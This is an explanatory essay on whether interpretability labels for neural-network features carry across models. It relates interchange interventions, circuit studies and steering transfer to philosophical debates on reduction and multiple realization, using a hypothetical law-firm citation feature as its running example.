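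Experimenters can't try every intervention on a network, so they usually swap activations between runs. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on a base input and a donor input, then rerun the base input with the activation under test replaced by its value from the donor run. If the base input is 2 and 3 and the donor input is 5 and 4, copying u in model A gives 20, as the algorithm predicts, but copying the first unit in model B gives 5 × 3 = 15. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

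For the citation feature, the base text might end with "the economy of the U.S." and the donor text with "410 U.S.". Copying only the feature's activation from the donor run into the base run should make a page number more probable. An experimenter could run the same pairs of texts through the home and target models and compare the shifts in probability.

A variable may also be spread over many neurons, so distributed alignment search, a common version of the method, rotates the list of activations before swapping part of it. The rotation is trained to make the swaps succeed as often as possible.

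### Rosaler's bridge maps

Rosaler (2013), in *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics*, uses a condition of the same form to explain reduction between theories that describe a system by a state and a rule for how that state changes over time. A bridge map translates each state of the more fundamental model into a state of the less fundamental one. The reduction works if, within some domain, applying the more fundamental model's rule and then translating the result gives approximately the same state as translating first and then applying the less fundamental model's rule.

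Take a quantum particle whose wave function is spread over a small region. The bridge map translates the wave function into a mean position and a mean momentum. According to Ehrenfest's theorem, the particle's mass times the acceleration of its mean position equals the force averaged over the whole region, whereas Newton's law uses the force at the mean position itself. If the force is proportional to −x³ and the spread is symmetrical, the two forces differ by a fraction

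3σ²/x̄²

where x̄ is the mean position and σ the standard deviation. When σ is 1% of x̄, the difference is 0.03% and the particle moves almost as Newton's law predicts. When σ is half of x̄, the difference is 75%. The bridge map is the same in both cases, but only the narrow wave function lies within the domain where it works.

Rosaler thinks this kind of reduction has much in common with Nagel's, and recommends doing it with "templates", which are deliberately incomplete proofs. A template can cover many systems, and filling in its gaps for one system makes the proof more complete but less general. The claim that every model in some class has a citation feature is a little like a template, because researchers must still fill in the layer, the dictionary and the feature's number for each model.

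Nobody seems to have connected Rosaler's bridge maps with causal abstraction in print. Williams and colleagues mention that formal philosophical work on causation and explanation influenced causal abstraction, but that work is separate from the literature on reduction. Rosaler's condition covers how a system evolves when left alone, so a map can meet it and still fail under the interventions that causal abstraction tests. Suppose we add a spare unit to model B that computes a × b but has no connection to the output. On every ordinary run, the unit's value equals the output, so a map that reads u from it appears correct. The map fails under intervention because setting the unit to 1 doesn't change the output.

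### The Clock and the Pizza

The best-studied real case is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers on a dial with 59 positions. They argued that accurate networks could be using different algorithms, though the networks usually learned to represent the numbers as points on circles.

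In the Clock algorithm, a network adds the two angles, much as a person moves the hour hand three hours on from 10. This requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 6 and 7 lies near the rim, while the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies closer to the centre and on the opposite side. Both are on the same line through the centre, as is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1. The network can therefore find the sum by identifying which line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint belongs to.

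The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. This weakness shows up in the score that each algorithm gives to a candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula makes the score depend on how far apart a and b are.

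Zhong and colleagues compared a network with fixed attention to one with learned attention. When they isolated a single circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the correct answer's score depended on the distance between a and b. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the learned-attention network 0.85. With a single circle isolated, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances, while the learned-attention network's accuracy did not depend on distance. The fixed-attention network normally covers these gaps by using several circles at once. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

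Two later papers, by overlapping teams, dispute the conclusion that the networks use different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both algorithms are versions of a more abstract one based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders left when a number below 91 is divided by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify it. For example, a remainder of 3 on division by 7 narrows the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and a remainder of 10 on division by 13 then leaves only 10. Since 59 is prime, it cannot be split into smaller factors like these. But a neuron can still respond to a group of answers that are neighbours once the numbers are rearranged around the circle, and only one answer remains where several of these groups overlap.

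McCracken and colleagues tested this on networks with one to four layers. In the networks without attention, they could replace the input to every neuron with a simple sum of sine waves, and the networks still got every answer right. Later layers of the transformers needed more complicated waves. The researchers compare the Clock and Pizza algorithms to two programs that carry out the same search, one storing its items in a linked list and the other in a queue.

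Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock algorithm does not arise naturally. In the first layer of both kinds of transformer, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of related neurons, and the inputs formed the flat disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts. The networks included some that Zhong and colleagues had published. Across 703 trained networks, the inputs that most strongly activated the neurons had nearly the same distribution in both kinds of transformer, although the small difference was statistically significant.

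This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer start in much the same way, but weaker evidence that they do the same work throughout, because the comparison rests mainly on the shape of the activations and not on swapping them. The networks also broke differently when Zhong and colleagues isolated a circle. They may well share an abstract algorithm, but predicting what happens when part of a network is removed requires details that the abstract description leaves out. A claim that two features do the same work therefore has to specify the level of description and the interventions it covers.

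### Equally accurate models with different circuits

Interchange interventions can also show how many components jointly perform a task. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 were 100% accurate. They then looked for the smallest set of units in each network whose activations, when copied from a donor run, changed the answer as predicted more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

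They repeated the search in six language models on the task of identifying the recipient in a sentence about two people. OpenAI's original GPT-2 small needed three attention heads. Five models of the same design, which differed from one another only in their random seed, needed two each. All six were at least 98.9% accurate.

Some of this variation comes from the pass mark. With a pass mark of 95% instead of 90%, the five models no longer all needed the same number of heads, and some needed three. One model went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training. Models that need different numbers of heads may still use the same algorithm, because three heads in one model can divide up the work that two do in another. But because the numbers differ, labels can't be copied from head to head on the assumption that each head has one counterpart.

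He and colleagues also worked out how many swaps such claims require. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap between a set's success rate and the pass mark, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of swaps.

### Carrying steering directions to another model

Several groups have tested whether an intervention designed for one model works in another. One such intervention is steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its output. To transfer a direction to another model, researchers usually fit a linear map between the two models and apply it to the direction.

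*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted the map to the vectors that models use to score possible next words. Directions from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 mostly had similar effects in the 8-billion version. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also steered larger models with directions from smaller ones, using maps fitted to activations on text. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tested directions that change the language of a response, moving them from the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to the 9-billion version. The results fell into two clusters. For some languages, the transferred direction worked about as well as the larger model's own, and for others it hardly worked at all.

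Success in such a test could come from pushing the model hard in almost any direction, or from a map that works only for the concepts used to fit it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) guards against both. It fits a rotation between models on one set of words and tests it on words that share no stems with the first set. It then compares the effect with that of a random direction and that of a rotation fitted to shuffled word pairs.

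Detecting a concept and changing it can also require different directions, even within one model. Suppose a model has two activations,

x = c + n and y = n

where c is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and n is unrelated noise. The best detector is x − y, which recovers c exactly. The cleanest way to add the concept is to raise x by 1 and leave y alone. Steering along the detector's direction would lower y as well, which has nothing to do with the concept. An SAE feature has the same two sides, in its encoder weights and its decoder direction.

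Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how well directions detect a concept and how well they steer the model, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For steering, they used the mean difference, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. They compared all directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the models towards true answers 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference.

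They then transferred both kinds of direction between models, using linear maps fitted to 12,800 neutral texts. Two concepts and six ordered pairs of models gave 12 comparisons. The transferred detectors kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own detectors. When used for steering, the transferred mean differences had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own. Transfer weakened steering more than detection in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

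Part of this gap may come from the method. The maps fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than the neutral ones. The detectors were also nearly perfect in the target models, which makes their losses look small. On a scale with no upper limit, they kept 65% to 79% of their performance and still did better than steering in nine comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker call the difference a tendency because nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria they had fixed in advance. This tendency suggests that the law firm is more likely to succeed in carrying over a detector of citations than a control for them.

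### Comparing algorithms without naming them

All of these tests need someone to say in advance what the feature or algorithm is supposed to do. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to find out whether two models solve a task by the same algorithm without knowing what that algorithm is. They start from the idea that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Their procedure approximates this as follows:

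1. Make variants of each model by altering components that do not matter for the task.
2. Compare the activations of one model's variant with those of the original model and with those of the other model, by how well a linear map can turn one set into another.
3. Repeat this many times in both directions, counting how often a variant is closer to its own original.

If the two models use the same algorithm, a variant should be closer to its own original only about half the time, which gives a score, called congruity, close to 1. If variants are always closer to their own originals, congruity is 0.

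Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and made 100 networks for each algorithm. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

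Sun and Toneva then turned to language models and the task of identifying a recipient. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 used one circuit for this task and the Pythia models used another. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why two of the Pythia models were more congruent with a GPT-2 model than expected.

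If the method is reliable, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a large one, at least for the task they tested. But making the variants requires knowing which components don't matter, and for the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on the earlier circuit studies for that information. The method also compares whole solutions to a task, so two models could use the same algorithm to handle citations even if a particular feature is mislabeled in both.

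### Maps that can match anything

Model B has no unit for the product, but a sufficiently flexible map can create one. Before swapping activations, we translate model B's two units with

φ(a, b) = (ab, b)

φ turns the base input 2 and 3 into (6, 3) and the donor input 5 and 4 into (20, 4). Copying the first entry from the donor gives (20, 3). Translating back gives 20/3 and 3 in the original units, which model B multiplies to output 20. As long as b is not zero, model B passes every interchange test for u because φ does the multiplication. No rotation could do this, since no weighted sum of a and b equals their product.

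This is a small instance of a theorem Sutter and colleagues proved, that an unrestricted map can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. In one experiment, they trained a network with three layers of 16 units to decide whether two pairs of vectors agreed, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. They then looked for a variable recording whether a pair matched. With rotations, success fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the variable was easier to find earlier. With nonlinear maps, success was nearly perfect in every layer, so the variable's apparent location depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps reached more than 80% success even on a version of the network with random weights.

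Sutter and colleagues got similar results for the recipient task in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, but nonlinear maps could still match them to the algorithm. The largest learned it only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complex map matched it to the algorithm nearly perfectly from the start of training. The success of rotations followed the model's performance more closely. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them to favour linear maps, but that they have no formal argument for doing so.

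Flexible maps did not always succeed. On the vector task, an algorithm that copied the first vector stayed near 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map. Maps that did well on the recipient task failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. We learn little about the model from a map that works only on familiar names, so researchers should test on new kinds of examples as well as new sentences. They can also report how success changes with the map's complexity, though there is no agreed rule for how much complexity to allow.

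### Many explanations of one small network

Restricting the map can still leave more than one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

They found 85 different circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They also tested two algorithms. One outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 and the inputs are not both 1. The other outputs 1 if only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Their intermediate variables are different:

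| Inputs | At least one | Not both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The variables of the first algorithm cannot distinguish the input (0, 1) from (1, 0), and those of the second cannot distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1). Yet the network matched both algorithms with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, and Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings in all. Each mapping assigned particular neurons to the variables and particular activations to the values 0 and 1.

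XOR has only four possible inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. A language model processes far more varied inputs, which could rule out many rival explanations, but it also has far more parts in which to find new ones. The experiment does not show which effect is larger.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. Researchers could tighten the criteria until fewer explanations pass, or require several independent kinds of evidence. They could instead be pragmatic and accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it. Sun and Toneva avoid choosing a single circuit by comparing whole families of networks that fit an explanation. But they note that if every map is allowed, the families become so large that the comparison becomes meaningless, so their approach also has to restrict which maps are allowed.

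Another response is explanatory pluralism, which Williams and colleagues use to defend different sets of features for different purposes. A biologist can study an animal's organs or its cells without saying which is the true level. Méloux and colleagues anticipate this response and argue that their case is harder, because both XOR algorithms have the same purpose and the same level of detail. Pluralism alone does not remove the conflict between them. The pragmatic response does, but only for tested interventions, since two mappings that agree on those may disagree about others.

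Even when a label is attached to a single feature, another feature may fit it too. If two features in the target dictionary both track citations and both make page numbers more probable, we can still say that the target model has a citation feature, but we can't identify either one as the model's only concept of a citation.

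## What to claim when the identity fails

Suppose the citation label half succeeds in the law firm's target model. Feature 11,902 of the target's dictionary is active on the tokens that the librarian marks as legal citations, with precision and recall both above 90%. In the home model, switching off feature 4,217 after "410 U.S." cuts the probability of a page number from 60% to 20%. In the target model, switching off feature 11,902 moves that probability only from 62% to 61%, although the model continues citations just as well as the home model does. Researchers retrain the target's dictionary, and the feature's counterpart behaves the same way. (The figures are invented, like the features.)

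The claim that feature 11,902 is the target model's concept of a legal citation has failed, because the identity required the feature to have the concept's effects too. The feature still finds citations, so the firm has to decide what to call it. Philosophers faced a similar choice over pain, money and temperature, none of which seems to correspond to a single physical property in every case. They were not writing about neural networks, so applying their cases to features is an inference.

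### A list of realizers

In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued that to show pain is a brain state, someone would have to find a single physical and chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. He thought it very unlikely that such a state exists. If it does not, pain is a case of multiple realization, and the different states that produce it are its realizers.

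Someone could save the identity by joining the realizers with "or", so that pain is state A or state B or state C. Putnam dismissed this move, and Fodor (1974) gave a reason for rejecting it in *Special Sciences*. His example is Gresham's law in economics, roughly that bad money drives out good. Every exchange of money is a physical event, but some involve strings of shell beads, some dollar bills, and some signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be a long list of unrelated things. Fodor takes the kinds of a science to be whatever its laws mention, and physics has no law about the category "beads or bills or signatures". So even a complete list cannot form one side of a bridge law.

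Fodor argues that a list need not obey a law even if every item on it does. He takes two laws, that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates and that friction causes heat. It follows that sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrates or heat. Fodor accepts that this sentence is true but denies that it is a law.

For citations, the list might be:

In the home model, a token is part of a legal citation if and only if feature 4,217 is active. The same is true of feature 11,902 in the target model. In a third model, a token is part of a legal citation if and only if feature 80 or feature 9,314 is active.

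Anyone who uses one of these three models could rely on the list, but it gives no hint of what a fourth model contains.

Critics say that Fodor asks too much of reduction. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, imagines a higher-level law that holds for one physical reason in some systems and for another in the rest. If physics explains both cases, it has reduced the law in one sense but not in another, and Block sees little interest in arguing over the word "reduction". In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) also rejects that argument, pointing out that scientists want depth as well as breadth and that no objective rule makes the more general explanation better. Fodor can agree with much of this, since he wrote that the main point of reduction is to find the mechanisms by which events come to obey higher-level laws.

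Fodor's account also allows exceptions. A higher-level law can fail in one system because the realizer there lacks the usual physical connection to the effect. "Citation features make page numbers more probable" could then still hold as a rough law, with feature 11,902 as an exception. But anyone could excuse any failure this way, so a claimed exception needs a mechanism to explain it. Researchers might show, for example, that the later layers of the target model barely respond to the feature's direction.

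### One law for each kind of model

David Lewis argued in 1969 that identities between mental and physical states always apply to a particular domain, so one state can be pain in humans and another can be pain in molluscs. He compared them to "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61", which contradict each other unless one is about this week and the other is about last week. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Clifford Hooker, Berent Enç and Patricia Churchland made a similar point about scientific reductions. The usual example is temperature, which on this view is mean kinetic energy in a gas, mean *maximal* kinetic energy in a solid, and something else in a plasma or in radiation.

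Some of these divisions are in the wrong place. The formula for a gas also covers ordinary plasmas and classical solids. Taking the maximum does not correct the formula where quantum effects make it fail. Radiation, fixed spins and the electrons in copper are better examples of systems that need a different formula.

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, gives such restricted laws a general form:

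If a system is of kind S, then it has property M if and only if it has property P.

Kim calls reductions that use them "local" and suspects that most successful reductions in science are of this kind. The claim about feature 4,217 already has this form if S is "version 1 of the home model, with dictionary A". The failure in the target model does not refute it.

The drawback of local laws is that evidence for one need not support another. Kim illustrates this with jade, which people once took for a single mineral but which is really two, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures. Suppose someone has examined millions of samples of jade, all green, and then discovers that every one was jadeite. The samples support "jadeite is green" but not "nephrite is green", so what looked like one well-tested law, "jade is green", is really two laws, and only the one about jadeite has been tested.

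The same mistake is easy to make with models. Researchers might find a citation feature in 50 transformers and see that it makes page numbers more probable in every one. All 50 are also instances of the claim "in transformers and recurrent networks, citation features make page numbers more probable". If the 50 transformers confirmed that claim, they would also confirm that citation features have this effect in recurrent networks, although nobody had tested one. Kim concludes that jade is not a scientific kind and that pain may not be one either. If pain isn't, there would be separate sciences of human pain and octopus pain, but no general science of pain. By the same argument, there might be no general science of citation features.

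Kim's critics think this goes too far. Fodor replied in 1997 that jade is two minerals under one name, whereas pain, defined by its causes and effects, is a genuine property that many states can produce. Gene Witmer pointed out that people generalise successfully about things that share only an abstract description, such as a good night's sleep. Block concedes more to Kim. According to the Encyclopedia, Block holds that properties that come from the peculiarities of one realizer will not carry over to others, but properties that some process of selection has favoured may carry over.

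Block's distinction fits the citation case well. Training rewards a model for predicting a page number after "410 U.S.", whichever features produce the prediction. We can therefore expect the next model to predict one too, but we should be less confident that a given feature will be responsible.

Local laws may also become too local. Brains differ between people, and one person's brain may produce the same mental state in different ways at different times. Kim replies that neuroscientists make progress because members of a species have similar enough brains, and admits that this similarity is lucky. Researchers who study networks cannot assume the same luck, because even retraining the dictionary on one model changes many of its features. If a feature does not return after retraining, claims about it should be limited to one dictionary rather than extended to the model.

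The property on the physical side can also change form from one domain to the next. The target model might handle citations with several directions that span a subspace, none of which is sufficient alone. A local law could then link the concept to a position in that subspace instead of to one feature.

### A corrected concept

Galileo's law gives falling bodies a constant acceleration. Newton's theory implies that gravity grows slightly stronger as a body approaches the Earth, by about 0.003% over a fall of 100 metres. Strictly, then, Newton's theory contradicts Galileo's law and yields a close relative of it. Kenneth Schaffner concluded in 1967 that a reduction may derive a corrected version of the old theory. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues developed this into what they call the generalized Nagel-Schaffner model, which Tešić, in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of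 Reduction*, breaks into three steps:

1. Add assumptions about the particular set-up to the reducing theory, and derive a special version of its laws.
2. Use bridge laws to translate those laws into the vocabulary of the old theory.
3. Show that the result is strongly analogous to the old theory.

"Strongly analogous" means the corrected laws keep all the essential terms of the old ones and are at least as accurate. The added assumptions must use the reducing theory's concepts and must not imply the old theory by themselves.

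A target feature might respond to citations of court decisions but hardly ever to citations of statutes. Under the label "legal citation", it might have a precision of 95% and a recall of 55%. If changing the label to "citation of a court decision" gives a precision of 94% and a recall of 93% on new passages, the correction is justified.

Any label will fit, though, if it is corrected enough. "Legal citation, except in footnotes, in Latin or after a semicolon" might score perfectly on the passages that suggested it. Hooker dealt with this problem in theories by treating correction as a matter of degree. At one end the old concept survives almost unchanged, and at the other it disappears, as phlogiston did from chemistry. For labels, the number of exceptions gives a rough measure of correction, and testing the label on new passages shows whether the exceptions were real. Sticker criticizes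 Schaffner, and Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues, for placing every added assumption inside one of the two theories. The decision to count "Id. at 12" as a citation belongs to neither theory, so researchers should publish a corrected label with its definition.

Feature 11,902 doesn't need a corrected label, because it already picks out the right tokens. The generalized model also allows partial reduction, which suits this feature. In a partial reduction, only the statements of the old theory that follow from the new theory are reduced. The bridge law for feature 11,902 implies that the feature will be active more often in court filings than in novels, but it implies nothing about page numbers.

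### A concept defined by its role

A mousetrap is anything that catches mice, whether it uses a spring or glue. Functionalists define mental states in the same way, by what causes them and what they cause. The entropy definition of temperature is similar.

*Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020) argues that such definitions change the standing of bridge laws. The reasoning for a gas goes like this:

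1. Temperature is the quantity that plays a certain role: bodies in thermal equilibrium have equal values of it, and heat flows from higher values to lower ones.
2. In a dilute classical gas, the quantity 2ē/3k plays that role.
3. Therefore, in such a gas, temperature is 2ē/3k.

The first statement is a definition and the second is a result in physics. The bridge law follows from them, so nobody has to guess it or adopt it by convention. Kim later developed a doctrine of functional reduction. Endicott (2023), in *Functional Reduction with a Third Step*, describes it as the final pillar of Kim's metaphysics.

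*Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* also stresses that several concepts can be defined together by their roles. For citations, researchers could define three variables at once. A volume number and a series title activate the first variable, which makes a page number more probable and activates the second. The second makes a year in brackets more probable and activates the third. Researchers can then test each link with interchange interventions, the swaps used in causal abstraction.

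Under a role definition, feature 11,902 is not the target model's citation variable, because its causes match but its effects do not. The target model still predicts page numbers, so some other part of it must produce those predictions. Researchers can use the definition to search for that part by switching off other features, singly and in groups, until the probability of a page number drops.

Kim doubts that defining a state by its role avoids the problem of the list. If A, B and C are the only states that play the pain role, then having a state that plays the role is the same as having A or B or C. Lawrence Shapiro raises a related dilemma. If two devices work in the same way, as a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one do, they do not count as different realizations. If they work differently, the laws they share will be dull, such as that all mousetraps catch mice.

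Laws shared by different systems can be informative. One definition of temperature, combined with a count of states, gives the right formula for slow gases, fast particles and spins. Labels have no comparable count. "Every citation variable responds to citations" is as uninformative as "every mousetrap catches mice", but adding effects to the role makes it more informative. Fewer variables will also fit a detailed role by accident. The many perfect mappings that Méloux and colleagues found for one tiny network illustrate how little a short list of requirements may rule out.

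### New words, and labels without identity

Sometimes no existing word fits a feature. Hewitt and colleagues argued in 2025 that people need new words for concepts that machines have and we lack. Suppose a feature is active on legal citations, Bible references and the numbers of engineering standards, which all direct a reader to a numbered place in another document. The label "legal citation" has poor precision for this feature, and no common English word covers all three, so a researcher could coin "locator".

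"Locator" could come to mean whatever activates the feature, which would violate Nagel's demand for independent evidence. To prevent this, researchers can teach people the word from a definition and some examples, then ask them to sort new passages without seeing the activations. If people disagree with one another, the word has no settled meaning yet. If they agree with one another but not with the feature, the word has a meaning but labels the feature badly.

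The most modest option is to keep the label without claiming an identity. In the generalized Nagel-Schaffner model, bridge laws may be plain correlations. Tešić explains that Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues regard explanation and a simpler inventory of the world as welcome but secondary. Their main aims are to show that two theories are consistent and to let evidence for one support the other. A correlation can serve the second aim for the law firm, because when feature 11,902 is active, the clerk has evidence that there is a citation to check. However, a correlation found in one body of text may not hold in another, and the only protection is to keep measuring it.

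The table sets out the evidence for each kind of claim and applies it to feature 11,902.

| Revised claim | Evidence that would justify it | Verdict for feature 11,902 |
|---|---|---|
| The identity holds in the home model only | Precision, recall and interventions in the home model, repeated after retraining | Defensible, but gives no information about the target |
| Different features realize the concept in different models | A separate test of every entry on the list | Belongs on a list of detectors, not on a list of controls |
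| A subspace realizes the concept in the target | Swapping the subspace shifts page-number probabilities on new passages, and swapping a random subspace of equal size does not | Untested; the feature may be one part of such a subspace |
| The concept is whatever plays its causal role | Tests of both causes and effects | Fails on effects |
| The feature stands for a new concept | People apply the new word consistently, and it fits new text better than the old one | No need, since the old label fits |
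| The label is useful, with no claim of identity | Precision and recall on the firm's own documents, measured again when the text or the model changes | Justified once the firm has tested its own documents |

The firm could therefore display "detects legal citations; no measured effect when switched off alone". The word "alone" is needed because another part of the model may take over when the feature is off. To rule that out, a researcher would have to switch off the likely substitutes at the same time.

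### How different two language models are

The kinetic formula for temperature doesn't apply to radiation, which has no molecules, or to a set of fixed spins, which has no motion. Two language models trained on similar text by similar methods are surely more alike than those systems are, so a label might hold across a wider range of models than the kinetic formula does across physical systems.

Block gives a general reason to expect similarity. His "Disney Principle" is that the laws of nature limit the ways of building something that does a given job, and that harder jobs leave fewer ways. Teacups think and talk in Walt Disney films, but a real thinker needs more structure than a teacup has. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design then push different systems towards similar solutions. But selection favours eyes that work, whatever they are made of, so Block expects more variety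 in materials than in design.

Language models are under similar pressure. Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its predictions, and most models share the transformer design, which limits the ways they can improve. We should therefore expect models to agree closely in what they predict, less closely in their algorithms, and least in the individual features that a dictionary picks out. SharedSAE's results partly fit this expectation, but its training rewarded agreement about which text activates a feature, so comparing that agreement with agreement about the feature's effects is not a clean test.

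Some apparent failures may also not be cases of multiple realization. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* argues that the evidence for multiple realization in nature is much weaker than Fodor supposed. One reason, given by William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, is that people describe mental states coarsely, so that humans and octopuses share "pain", but describe brains finely, so that any small difference counts as a different brain state. Researchers do the same if they use a concept as broad as "legal citation" and then demand a near-perfect match between single features. It would be fairer to match "citation of a Supreme Court decision" to one feature, or "legal citation" to a group of features.

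Shapiro's corkscrews suggest another check. Someone could rotate the activations at one layer and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. Every output would stay the same, so by Shapiro's standard the two versions would differ no more than corkscrews of different colours. But the old labels on single neurons in that layer would no longer fit, so a label can fail to transfer even when nothing of interest about the model has changed.

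These arguments make wide domains plausible but don't show where those domains end. The kinetic formula may fail where the assumptions in its derivation don't hold, but most labels have no derivation, only a record of successes. If a label passed in all 12 models chosen at random from some class, its failure rate in that class could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. If all 12 were transformers, the results would be no evidence about other designs, just as samples of jadeite are no evidence about nephrite.

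Researchers also don't know which kinds of model to name in a local law. Kim's S would have to be a property of a model that can be measured before anyone trains a dictionary and that predicts whether the label will transfer. Until someone finds such a property, it is safest to claim a label only for the models in which it has passed the test.

### The strong feature hypothesis

All of these fallback claims assume that concepts correspond to something like features. The strongest version of that assumption is that every variable a network uses is a direction in its activation space, and that each direction has a meaning a person can understand on its own. If both were true, a large enough dictionary would completely describe the model, and someone could in principle make the model safe by checking its features one by one.

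Some researchers who work on SAEs doubt this strong feature hypothesis. They accept a weaker version, now well supported, that networks represent many concepts as directions. They argue that a program's variables need not refer to anything outside it. A counter that records how many times a loop has run is essential to a program, but it matches nothing in the input or output, and we could not interpret it without understanding the loop. They also argue that a feature's meaning may depend on the task. In small models, features that track whether a noun is singular or plural can look more specific if we read only their strongest examples.

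The sceptics also argue that a system can know something without having any part that stands for it. A chess program may choose one move over another because it searched 200 moves ahead and the first led to better positions on average. No variable in the program represents the reason for the choice. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. On this view, a feature is sometimes only a by-product of the computation. That would explain feature 11,902, which might track citations while other parts of the model produce the page numbers.

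Explaining understanding by features also risks a regress. If a model understands citations by having a citation feature, we can ask how the feature understands them, and another feature inside it would only raise the question again.

The regress has a fairly simple answer, which is that a feature doesn't have to understand anything. Its activation is a number that earlier weights produce and later weights use, and an explanation can end with those weights. We can answer the loop counter objection by giving up the second part of the hypothesis. Networks might compute entirely with directions even if many of them mean nothing to us, and the atomic theory of Peng and colleagues is a testable claim of this kind. The chess program is harder to dismiss. Even the sceptics would be surprised to find a literal search like that inside a language model's weights, but the example only has to show that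 tacit knowledge is possible.

A defender of one label can also point out that these doubts concern complete catalogues. The claim about feature 4,217 requires only that one concept have one feature in one model, which the weak hypothesis allows. The doubts do matter when a search finds nothing. If the law firm finds no feature for invented case names in its next model's dictionary, the model may still invent them.
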